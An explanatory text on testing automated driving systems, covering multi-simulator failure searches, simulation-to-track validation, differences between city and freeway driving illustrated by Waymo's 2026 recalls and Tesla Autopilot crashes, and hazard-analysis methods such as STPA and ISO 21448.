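The search favours new roads on which the car strays far, and by about the same amount, in both simulators. It compares roads on each of these measures separately, and ranks one road above another if it is better on at least one measure and no worse on the rest. A road counts as a failure if the car strays more than 2.2 metres in both simulators.

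The researchers compared MultiSim with a search in a single simulator and with digital siblings, an earlier method by Biagiola and colleagues. Digital siblings runs a separate search in each of two simulators, then reruns each search's roads in the other simulator and keeps the failures that occur in both. Either search can waste hours refining roads that cause failures only in its own simulator.

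The researchers tested three lane-keeping systems: DAVE-2, a convolutional neural network; ViT, a vision transformer; and a retrained version of TCP, one of the models in the Fail2Drive table. Each had trained on images from all three simulators, so unfamiliar graphics are an unlikely cause of the failures. For a sample of the failures, the researchers reran the road five times in every simulator the search had not used. A failure counted as simulator-agnostic only if the car failed in every rerun.

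On average, 47% of the failures found with one simulator met this standard, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 70% for MultiSim.

The gap between 47% and 70% exaggerates the benefit of MultiSim's search. MultiSim's failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in only one more, whereas failures from a single simulator had to recur in two more, so some of the gap would exist even if the search were no better. The comparison with digital siblings is fairer. The difference in rates there is small, although MultiSim found up to 3.4 times as many simulator-agnostic failures. For DAVE-2, searching in Udacity alone produced about as many simulator-agnostic failures as searching in the best pair of simulators, but also more false ones.

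The averages also hide large differences between systems. When MultiSim searched with BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of DAVE-2's failures and 98% of ViT's recurred in Udacity, but only about 25% of TCP's did. The best pair for TCP was BeamNG and Udacity, with 80% of failures recurring. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that BeamNG and Donkey expose faults in control because their physics differ, while BeamNG and Udacity expose faults in perception because they draw the road differently. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and have not tested it, so a tester with a new driving system would not know which pair to choose.

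MultiSim reports fewer false failures but misses more real ones. It discards a failure if the car passes in either of its two simulators, even though the simulator where the car fails may be closer to reality. Its rerun check also requires the car to fail five times in a row. A car that fails a road 90% of the time would do so only 59% of the time, so the check would reject this serious fault 41% of the time.

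### When is a cheap simulator good enough?

MultiSim runs every scenario twice, which takes a lot of computing time. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) instead try to predict which scenarios need a detailed simulator. SimFusion pairs a detailed simulator with a simple one that gives the driving system the exact positions of objects and uses simplified vehicle physics. In their tests, the simple simulator was 1.8 to 4 times as fast.

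SimFusion first runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and records whether their verdicts match. It uses these results to train a classifier that takes a scenario's parameters and estimates the probability that the simulators will agree, without having to predict how the car will drive. For emergency braking, the parameters are the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian starts to cross. During the search, SimFusion runs a scenario in the less detailed simulator if the estimate is above 0.8 and in the more detailed one otherwise.

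Both driving systems in the study also run on real research vehicles. Autoware Mini had to brake for a pedestrian and respond to a vehicle cutting in, with CARLA as the more compute-intensive simulator. FrenetiX had to change lanes on a motorway, with BeamNG in that role. The two simulators gave the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but nearly all of these were passes, and only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both.

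The researchers write that most disagreements were failures the faster simulator missed, but their precision and recall figures imply that failures occurring only in the faster simulator were more common. Either way, the faster simulator caught at most about a quarter of the failures that occurred in the slower one. It is therefore unreliable for identifying dangerous scenarios and is mainly useful for running through harmless ones quickly.

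| Method | Average failures found per search, confirmed in the expensive simulator |
|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 7.6 |
| Expensive simulator only | 73.7 |
| Model that predicts test results, with the expensive simulator where it is unsure | 96.1 |
| SimFusion | 156.0 |

SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the slower simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of that simulator. These figures leave out the time needed to collect the training pairs, which was 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini. Spreading that time over six searches raised the average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds.

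To test how much the classifier contributes, the researchers replaced it with a random choice of simulator. The full version found 17% more failures than the random one for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX. They conclude that the gains come from the classifier, but most of the benefit seems to come from adding a fast simulator, because the improvement over random choice is much smaller than the improvement over the slower simulator alone.

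SimFusion is also much better at finding failures than at showing that a scenario is safe. In a sample of scenarios that had passed in the faster simulator, 20% of those for emergency braking and 16% of those for the motorway lane change failed in the slower one. A team looking for bugs can accept these misses because it finds more bugs in the same computing time, but a team estimating how often the system fails can't count passes in the faster simulator as evidence. The slower simulator's results, which serve as the truth in this study, may also be wrong.

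### From the simulator to the test track

Testers need a real car to find out whether failures in simulation also happen on a real road. For *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues made a detailed virtual copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the hesitation lasted. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian.

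Researchers simulated 1,294 versions of a scenario, of which 2% were unsafe. They then repeated seven of the versions on a test track with a pedestrian dummy and a Lincoln sedan running Apollo, an open-source driving system.

| Result in simulation | Versions chosen | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe versions | 3 | 10 | 1 |
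| Safe, with only safe versions nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

62.5% of the runs predicted to be unsafe were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy, and 93.3% of the runs predicted to be safe were safe. This is good evidence that simulation helps testers choose track tests. Unsafe versions were rare in the simulator, so a few hand-picked track tests could easily have missed them.

The evidence that a simulated pass means safety is much weaker. In one version, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the track. Even in a version from the safest group, the car stayed 5.45 metres away in simulation but came within 2.79 metres in one track run. Five runs without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 45% at 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

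The 93.3% figure is also less reassuring than it sounds, because passes are so common that even a small error rate among them matters. If one in fifteen of the 98% of versions that were safe in simulation were unsafe on the track, there would be about five times as many missed failures as correctly predicted ones. The true ratio is probably lower, because the one missed failure came from versions that Fremont and colleagues had chosen for being close to unsafe ones.

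Some of the mismatch came from the track equipment. The dummy's motor could not start automatically at the right moment, so someone watched a countdown and triggered it by hand. To remove this error, the researchers took the actual timings from four track runs and simulated each run five more times. They compared the paths by their largest deviation in space or time, where 1 means one metre or one second. The simulated paths differed from the real ones by 5 to 11, and from each other by about 1 to 4.

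The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope accurately. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation between repeated simulations must have come from Apollo or the timing of its connection to the simulator. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulation was realistic enough to suggest tests but not to guarantee how the real car would behave.

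They studied one manoeuvre with an old version of Apollo. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs, which helps explain the narrow scope. Researchers have continued to compare virtual and physical driving, for example in *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023).

### When simulators share a mistake

MultiSim had no such check against a real car. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco assume that a failure in all three simulators is a true defect in the driving system. That would be a strong inference if the simulators' errors were independent. Suppose each of two simulators produces a false failure in a share e of harmless scenarios, and that ρ is the correlation between their errors. The share in which both produce a false failure is

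e² + ρe(1 − e).

If e = 10% and the two simulators' errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong in 1% of harmless scenarios. A correlation of 0.5 raises this to 5.5%. With perfect correlation it is 10%, the same as for one simulator, so the second adds nothing. The same formula applies to missed failures. For example, if every simulator overestimates tyre grip, a car can pass in all of them and still slide off a real bend.

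Nobody can estimate ρ from simulations alone, since that requires knowing which results are wrong. But it is probably above zero, because the simulators have much in common. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and rigid-body physics. All three simulators received roads from the same generator, showed the same kind of sunny scenery and used the same 2.2-metre limit. If the generator produces bends that no engineer would build, the car may leave the lane in every simulator, and we would learn little about how it would do on real roads.

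Checking whether simulators agree still helps filter out failures caused by the quirks of a single simulator, such as the Udacity car's weak steering. It works best when the simulators differ in the respect that matters for the test, and two simulators built on the same engine may not differ in that respect.

An alternative is to assess the simulator itself. In November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported on ISO/PAS 34506, an International Organization for Standardization specification for qualifying virtual test environments. The specification covers how the environment performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. MultiSim's results show why testers' use of a simulator should be assessed separately, since the same pair of simulators gave very reliable failures for DAVE-2 but mostly unreliable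 ones for TCP.

The specification is meant to support evidence submitted under two recent United Nations rules for automated driving, Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both rules require manufacturers to show that their test environments are credible and fit for purpose. Even with a qualified simulator, manufacturers must also supply results from test tracks and real roads.

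## What do city streets and high-speed roads each demand of a driving agent?

A freeway, or motorway in British English, is a road that vehicles enter and leave by ramps and that no other road crosses on the same level. American engineers call all other roads surface streets, from quiet residential roads to fast arterials with traffic lights. A driving agent's good record on one type of road often doesn't carry over to the other, even though it has to steer, brake and watch other vehicles on both.

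Developers long treated freeways as the easier place to begin. As Lee (2025) explains in *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service*, a car there mainly has to stay in its lane and keep its distance, and it rarely meets pedestrians, cyclists or complicated junctions. By 2013 Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, could drive on freeways with an employee supervising. But Waymo did not offer driverless freeway rides to the public until November 2025, about five years after it launched its driverless taxis on surface streets. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, has called freeway driving very easy to learn but very hard to master, according to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*

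### The demands side by side

The distances in this table assume 30 mph in the city and 65 mph on the freeway.

| Demand | City street | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| Road users | Many kinds, including cyclists, children and delivery drivers | Mostly cars and trucks, occasionally road workers, police or stranded drivers |
| Negotiation and right of way | At junctions, crossings and narrow gaps | Mainly when merging and changing lanes |
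| Signs and human directions | Frequent and close by | Less frequent, and the car may have to act on them long before it reaches the hazard |
| Sensing range needed to stop | About 28 m | About 99 m |
| Time to decide | The car can often slow to a crawl and decide later | The car covers 29 m during each second of doubt |
| Cost of needless braking | Delay, and a risk of a rear-end crash | The same, plus a slow or stationary car in fast traffic |
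| Hard events per mile | Common | Rare |
| Stopping in the lane | Usually tolerable | Often a hazard in itself |

Most of the difficulty in a city comes from other people. A cyclist, a van driver and the agent may all be heading for the same gap, and the agent has to work out who will give way. Freeway drivers negotiate less often but at higher speed. Waymo's cars obey the speed limit except in rare situations, so Lee thinks they could be significantly slower than the traffic around them. Other drivers would then overtake them and cut in more often than they do around a human who keeps up with traffic. Scenarios sampled from recordings of human-driven cars would probably contain too few of these cut-ins.

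City drivers are used to police officers overruling traffic lights, but human directions can be harder to recognise on a freeway. In a traffic break, for example, patrol cars slow down in front of traffic to hold it back. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes a Waymo car that tried to pass patrol cars doing this on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November 2026. The road beyond the patrol cars is open during a traffic break, which could mislead an agent that mainly looks for free space.

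Difficult events are rare on freeways, which makes it hard to test a driving agent there. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent mishandles one difficult event in fifty, and that such events occur every 10 miles in a city and every 1,000 miles on a freeway. In 100,000 miles of road testing in each place, its developers would see about 200 failures in the city but only two on the freeway. They could easily dismiss two failures as bad luck, even though the agent is equally bad at handling difficult events in both places.

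### How far ahead must the car see?

A car that has to stop first travels at its full speed v for a reaction time t, and then brakes with a deceleration a. The total distance is

d = v × t + v² ÷ (2a).

If a car takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², which is hard but possible on a dry road, it needs about 28 metres to stop from 30 mph (13.4 m/s). It travels 13.4 metres before braking and 15.0 metres while braking. From 65 mph (29.1 m/s), it needs about 99 metres, with 29.1 metres before braking and 70.4 metres while braking.

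| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total | Total if a slippery road halves the braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 13 m | 15 m | 28 m | 43 m |
| 40 mph | 18 m | 27 m | 45 m | 71 m |
| 65 mph | 29 m | 70 m | 99 m | 170 m |

The speed slightly more than doubles from the top row to the bottom row, but the total distance becomes three and a half times as long, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

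Suppose the agent reliably recognises a stationary obstacle at 60 metres. From 30 mph, it stops with more than 30 metres to spare. From 65 mph, with the same sensors and software, it has only 31 metres left when it starts to brake, and it hits the obstacle at about 49 mph.

Distant objects are also harder to recognise. A traffic cone at 99 metres fills about a twelfth as many pixels in the camera image as one at 28 metres, because it appears three and a half times smaller in both height and width. The one-second reaction time in the formula starts only when the agent recognises that it has to stop. If it needs another second to decide whether a shape is a stopped car or a shadow, it travels 13 metres further in the city and 29 metres further on the freeway.

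This affects the test as well as the car. A freeway scenario has to place hazards 100 to 200 metres away, so a simulator that renders distant objects crudely is poorly suited to such scenarios. The test also has to cover enough time. NAVSIM, the open-loop benchmark mentioned earlier, scores four-second plans. A car braking as above needs 3.2 seconds to stop from 30 mph and 5.8 seconds from 65 mph, so a four-second plan can include a complete stop in the city but not on the freeway.

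### Is it safe to stop?

A city agent that does not understand a situation can usually slow down and look again. In explaining Waymo's trouble on freeways, Clubic says that braking is often enough to get out of a confusing situation between 15 and 40 km/h, but that near 100 km/h the stopping distance is much longer and a mistake involving a road worker or a stranded driver is almost always fatal. Asking for help is also harder at high speed, because a remote operator takes time to answer. A taxi stopped at the kerb can wait for the answer, but one travelling at 65 mph covers 290 metres in ten seconds.

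Needless hard braking endangers the driver behind on both kinds of road. Suppose a car brakes at 6 m/s², and the driver behind, following one second back, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. By then the car in front has slowed by 9 metres per second, or about 20 mph. That difference in speed stays the same until the cars collide, about four seconds after the first car brakes from 65 mph, or a little over two seconds after it brakes from 30 mph. The impact speed is therefore no higher on the freeway than on the city street, but the freeway collision leaves two damaged cars in a lane where other drivers arrive at 65 mph.

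Stopping in the lane is dangerous mainly because of those later drivers. A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a driving system should reach when it cannot continue its trip. On a quiet street, the car may reach it by stopping where it is and switching on its hazard lights. The same stop is more dangerous on a freeway. Suppose a bend hides the stopped car until another driver is 80 metres away, and that driver reacts in 1.5 seconds. At 30 mph the driver would stop with 45 metres to spare, but at 65 mph would hit the car at about 45 mph.

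A freeway agent that has to stop because of a fault needs to reach the shoulder or the next exit, perhaps by crossing two lanes of traffic with that fault still present. Some stretches have no shoulder, and in a construction zone workers may be using it. Testers also need an oracle that checks where the car stops. If the only rule is that the car must not collide, a car that stops in the fast lane will pass the test whenever the scenario ends before the next vehicle arrives.

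### One closed lane on two roads

Cones that close a lane are a routine sight on both kinds of road. On a city street with one lane in each direction, imagine that a crew has put cones around an open manhole. The agent has to infer

- that the cones mark the edge of a closed area, with no drivable gaps between them
- that it may cross the centre line here, although it normally may not
- whether the oncoming driver will wait or come through first
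- whether a person in a high-visibility vest is directing traffic or just working
- where pedestrians will walk if the crew has blocked the pavement.

If the agent can't answer one of these questions, it can stop before the cones and wait. Other drivers may get annoyed, but they can see it and are moving slowly.

On a three-lane freeway, a crew has closed the right-hand lane for a mile at night. No oncoming driver can use the same lane, and pedestrians are unlikely. But the agent has to infer

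- from signs, before it can see any cones, that the lane will end and it must find a gap to its left
- that widely spaced cones form a single boundary
- that the lane behind them is closed, although it may be the emptiest part of the road
- that it should not use that lane to get away from a lesser hazard, such as a slow truck
- that a closed ramp on its route means it needs a new route, even if its map shows the ramp as open
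- if it has already entered the closed lane, that it is among workers and must slow down and get out safely.

The spacing of the cones makes this harder. Alongside a closed lane, American federal guidance allows up to 2 feet between cones for every mile per hour of the speed limit, which is 60 feet (18 metres) at 30 mph and 130 feet (40 metres) at 65 mph. A car can steer through a 40-metre gap, and human drivers know not to only because they recognise that the cones form a single barrier.

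An agent can rely on only one part of a roadworks scene, as PlanT 2.0 did with the cones in CARLA. To find out what an agent relies on, a tester has to vary the signs, the cones and the gaps between cones separately. On a freeway, the tester also has to vary the traffic beside the closed lane, because an agent that stays out of that lane on an empty road could still drive between the cones to avoid a truck.

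### Waymo's first freeway recall

This combination occurred on real roads in 2026. Waymo had expanded to freeways in stages. When it announced driverless freeway trips for its employees in Phoenix, in *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024), it had already driven millions of freeway miles in cars and trucks with a specialist on board. Waymo said it had prepared through structured testing, simulation and driving on public roads. Public freeway rides began in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, and Waymo later added Miami and Austin.

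American manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of how its cars entered freeway construction zones. Waymo filed it on 17 June 2026, and the recall covers 3,871 vehicles, all with the fifth generation of its driving system and all able to drive on freeways without a driver. The account lists 13 entries:

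| Date | Place | Entries | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | The same |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes with active construction |

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April events until it had measures in place to improve how its cars detect and respond to closures. The seven events listed for May happened after that.

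Waymo says its software either wrongly prioritised avoiding another hazard on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Testers can expose a recognition failure by varying the signs, cones and lighting on an otherwise empty road. To expose a failure of priorities, they need a closure and a competing hazard in the same scenario, because a car that handles each alone may still choose wrongly when it meets both. Waymo does not say how many of the May entries each fault caused, or why its software ranked the hazards as it did.

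Clubic reports a possible explanation from Phil Koopman, an autonomous vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University. He thinks Waymo has struggled with details such as a gap between two cones since it moved to an end-to-end system, which learns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. Such a system can go wrong when familiar things appear in unusual contexts. This fits the shortcut learning seen in CARLA, but it is an outsider's opinion, and the recall filing neither confirms nor rules it out.

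The public record does not show which scenarios Waymo had simulated or how its cars performed in them. If nobody had generated a lane closure with a second hazard beside it, Waymo would need to improve its scenario generation. If Waymo had run such scenarios and the cars passed because the simulator was wrong, it would need to improve the simulator. If the cars failed and Waymo judged the situation too rare to delay the launch, it would need to improve its estimates of how often its cars encounter it.

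Crash data would not have revealed this scenario either. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that at the time of the recall, NHTSA's data included only four incidents involving Waymo cars on or near freeways in the Phoenix area. None were in a construction zone, so the six April entries evidently were not included. The same article cites research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that put Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix 76% below that of human drivers, although the researchers cautioned that such comparisons are difficult. A fleet can have a low crash rate and still repeatedly drive into closed lanes if nobody is in them.

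### Has freeway service resumed?

It resumed in the summer of 2026 and stopped again in November. In the version of its recall report filed with NHTSA on 2 July, Waymo describes a software update that improves recognition of construction zones, gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Slowing helps even if the car isn't sure whether it is in a construction zone, because dropping from 65 to 45 mph cuts the stopping distance from 99 to 54 metres by the formula above. Waymo also made operational changes to keep cars away from planned construction zones and to give remote staff more scope to help a car that has entered one.

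The update also covers how the cars respond to emergency vehicles in construction zones. A passenger's post, reproduced in SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026), suggests why. The passenger described a car that drove through cones, swerved around large trucks and sped away from the police.

All the affected cars had the new software by 29 June. Waymo says freeway driving resumed on 25 June, presumably without public riders. Public freeway rides returned on 29 July, beginning in Phoenix, as Engadget reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Company officials said the cars had gone through simulation and testing for construction zones during the break, but again did not name the scenarios.

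The problem returned between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo counted eight more incidents in closed lanes, and three more followed on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Clubic adds that the last three came three days after Waymo changed where its cars could drive in order to reduce this risk. None of the eleven incidents involved a collision or an injury.

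On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department called Waymo's freeway operations an imminent hazard because cars kept entering construction zones with workers present (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets but continued to test there with specialists behind the wheel. It filed a new recall on 19 November. The remedy was still unfinished, according to the Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers reported on 30 November that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles and that freeway rides were still suspended.

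According to Potter, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it can return to California's freeways. Replaying the 13 entries from the spring would be poor evidence of that, since the engineers may have adjusted the software until the car passed all 13. Research models in CARLA may likewise pass scenarios because they have practised them. Testers would need closures with layouts, signs and surrounding traffic that the engineers had not used while fixing the fault.

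The incidents also cluster in time, with 15 of the 24 in the two recalls happening on three days (19 April, 18 May and 9 November). This is probably because every car in the fleet runs similar software, so a closure that misleads one car can mislead the next. The rule of three assumes independent runs, but a hundred Waymo cars passing the same cones are closer to one run repeated a hundred times. Many freeway miles without an incident would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than the mileage suggests if they included only a few different closures.

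### Floods on faster roads

City streets and freeways differ partly in speed, and trouble can start well below 65 mph. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water and identified it as potentially impassable, but only slowed down and carried on. The resulting recall covers 3,791 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed on 6 May. The stated defect is that the car may slow but not stop when it detects potentially impassable water on a higher-speed road.

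The fault seems to lie in the agent's decision rather than in detection, since the car had recognised the hazard. Its software may have treated stopping on a faster road as dangerous, which is often correct, and so required stronger evidence before stopping. Waymo does not say this in the filing, but it would explain why the defect is limited to higher-speed roads. Stopping distance is an unlikely explanation. At 40 mph a car needs about 45 metres to stop on a dry road or 71 metres on a slippery one, and a car that has already slowed needs less.

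A flood on a 25 mph street is therefore a poor substitute for a flood on a 40 mph street in testing. The agent should respond to the same water in the same way on both, but it weighs the drawbacks of stopping differently. The test should cover the same flood at several speed limits, with and without traffic behind, and record the speed at which the agent no longer stops.

Waymo's first remedy was to narrow its operational design domain, using weather-based controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. All the affected cars received these limits on 20 April, but the recall report describes the final remedy as still in development. NHTSA told Waymo in a letter about the recall to file an amended report once it could describe that remedy. The limits reduce the chance that a car will encounter deep water on a fast road, but they don't teach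 it to stop, and it may still encounter deep water there if a pipe bursts on a sunny day.

### A highway system among crossing traffic

Problems can also arise when drivers use a system built for freeways on roads with junctions. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined two such fatal crashes in Florida. Both involved Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises.

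In May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a divided highway near Williston when a truck turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath. The road had a 65 mph limit and resembled a freeway in most respects, but vehicles could cross it at junctions. The NTSB found that the car's automated control system was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path and did not do so. Neither the automatic emergency braking nor the collision warning activated.

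In March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 in Delray Beach hit a truck in much the same way. The truck had pulled out of a private driveway and was crossing the highway. The driver had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds earlier, and the car was travelling at about 69 mph where the limit was 55. At that speed, a car covers about 300 metres in ten seconds, and the formula gives a stopping distance of 110 metres. Neither the driver nor the system took evasive action.

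The NTSB attributed both crashes to truck drivers who failed to yield and Tesla drivers who relied too much on the automation. It also criticised Tesla for letting drivers use the system in conditions it was not designed for. After the Williston crash, the board had recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards against such use. Tesla held that drivers decide where to use the system because they supervise it.

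Tesla's argument is somewhat persuasive for a feature that requires an attentive driver, but it makes safety depend on the driver knowing which scenarios the developers left out. A scenario set for limited-access highways, the only roads that the international standard ISO 34502 covers, should not include a truck crossing at right angles. But developers are mistaken if they assume that the system will be used only on those roads when nothing restricts it to them.

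A motorway system's inability to handle a village street does not count as a failure if the system will not operate there. If drivers can switch it on there, testers need to check whether it detects that it has left its operational design domain. The Williston highway would be a useful test, because long stretches of it looked like a freeway and the evidence that it wasn't one was a gap in the central reservation.

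### Few experiments use one agent on both roads

Recalls and crash investigations show how particular systems failed, but they can't isolate the effect of road type. To do that, researchers would have to run the same agent on both kinds of road and report the results separately, which few published experiments do. The SimFusion study, for instance, used a separate driving system for its motorway lane change. Fail2Drive compared categories of events, but not city streets with freeways.

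*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys about 100 papers on agents that learn to drive in the CARLA simulator by trial and reward. It lists generalization across diverse environments as an open problem even though CARLA has both urban and highway scenes, so the simulator is not the obstacle.

A useful experiment would need more than a city-trained agent and a freeway test. Write S(A, B) for the success rate of an agent trained on road type A and tested on road type B. Suppose, with invented figures, that

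- S(city, city) = 85%
- S(city, freeway) = 60%
- S(freeway, freeway) = 70%.

The city agent loses 25 percentage points when it moves to the freeway. But even an agent trained on freeways succeeds only 70% of the time there, so the loss from unfamiliarity is

S(freeway, freeway) − S(city, freeway) = 10 percentage points.

The other 15 points arise because the freeway test is harder than the city test when each agent is tested on the road type it was trained on. Without the third figure, researchers would attribute the whole drop to poor transfer. They would also have to give both agents similar amounts of training data and repeat the runs, since CARLA's results vary.

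Waymo's fleet is the closest real-world equivalent to such an experiment, because the same cars drive on surface streets and freeways. But the comparison is not controlled, because the software changed several times during 2026 and the cars met different closures in different cities. The recall filings also omit freeway mileage and the number of closures that cars handled correctly, so no one can calculate from them how often a Waymo car fails at a closed lane.

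## How do evaluators find assumptions that developers never tested?

Every driving system relies on conditions that its developers took for granted, such as pedestrians crossing at crosswalks or the back of a bus following the front. If no test has varied such a condition, it is an untested assumption. The system can pass every test while the condition holds, so the results don't show that the system depends on it. Evaluators therefore have to search for these assumptions, and they can start from the system's commands, its weaknesses, its past incidents or the ideas of people who did not build it.

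### Why developers' tests miss what the design missed

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB found that the car's software could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

The team behind such a design might also write its tests. The requirements describe pedestrians at crosswalks, so the test writer produces perhaps hundreds of crosswalk scenarios with different walking speeds and weather. The programmer who builds the simulated pedestrians gives them routes over crosswalks. Coverage reaches 100% because it counts only situations in the requirements. This can happen without anyone being careless, because anyone who had thought of the missing case would probably have put it in the design.

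A company may already know about a case that its software doesn't handle. The operators who sat in Uber's test cars to supervise them told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing midblock, and Uber's training had prepared them for it. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but the software still had no goal to assign to jaywalkers.

Testers recognise the problem. Beringhoff, Greenyer and colleagues (2022), in *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles*, interviewed 13 experts, ten of them from industry. One called "Which scenarios do I test?" the key question. Another thought testers should ask whether they had not yet considered some effects, and a third wanted independent reviewers to check how companies select their scenarios.

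### Looking for unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the commands a system gives. Many older methods start from parts that could break. Those methods would not have helped much in Tempe, where Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked too late, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The technical investigation identified no hardware or software failure.

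An STPA analysis of a car's behaviour after a collision would go through four steps.

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. One hazard here is that the car moves while a person is trapped under it.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what information comes back. In Cruise's case, software chose a response to the collision, the car carried it out, the sensors reported back, and remote staff could connect by video.
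3. They take each command and ask when it would be unsafe, using four standard questions.
4. For each unsafe command, they work out what could lead the software or a person to give it.

Applied to the command "pull over", the four questions in step 3 give results like these:

| Question | Unsafe case |
|---|---|
| What if the command is missing when the car needs it? | The car stays in a busy lane after a light scrape |
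| What if the car gets the command when it is harmful? | The car pulls over with a person underneath |
| What if the timing or order is wrong? | The car moves before remote staff have looked at the scene |
| What if the action ends too soon or lasts too long? | The car keeps pulling over although something is holding its wheels |

The last three happened in October 2023. According to Koopman's timeline, the car began to move again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, and remote staff connected while it was already pulling over. One wheel spun against the trapped pedestrian about two seconds into the manoeuvre, but the car took another five seconds to stop.

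Analysts find the assumptions in Step 4. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise explained that its software had misclassified the run-over as a side impact. The analysts would ask what else could cause the same error. Perhaps the sensors cannot detect objects close to the bumper, or the software loses track of a pedestrian and then behaves as if she had left. Koopman found signs of both. Evaluators can then vary each of these conditions in tests.

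STPA gives no probabilities, so testers cannot tell from a long list of unsafe commands which to run first. It also depends on step 2, because if the analysts leave the remote staff out of the control structure, they will never ask what happens when those staff are late or wrong.

### Looking for triggering conditions

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise even when every component works as designed. The standard distinguishes a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in the system, from a triggering condition, which is the feature of a scenario that turns the weakness into hazardous behaviour. For example, if a car's sensors cannot see beneath it, that is a functional insufficiency, and a person under the car is a triggering condition.

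The standard sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | Area 1: developers have shown that the system copes | Area 4: the system would cope, but nobody has checked |
| **Unsafe** | Area 2: developers know that the system fails | Area 3: the system would fail, and nobody knows |

Evaluators try to shrink area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios) by finding its scenarios, which moves them into area 2 (known hazardous scenarios). Developers can then fix the system, which moves the scenarios into area 1 (known scenarios that are not hazardous), or narrow the operational design domain so that the car should not meet them. Waymo first responded to flooded roads by narrowing the domain.

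Evaluators can search for triggering conditions by following information through the system and asking what on the road could cause an error at each stage. Examples include glare or an object too close to the car at the sensing stage, and a road user who moves unusually at the prediction stage.

For example, on 23 March 2023 in San Francisco, a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus, which bends in the middle. Cruise said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) that the car first detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop, but then the rear section hid the front one. The software assumed that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, even though the rear was visibly slowing down, so the car braked too late. The triggering condition is that the rear section hides the front one and the bus brakes within a few seconds.

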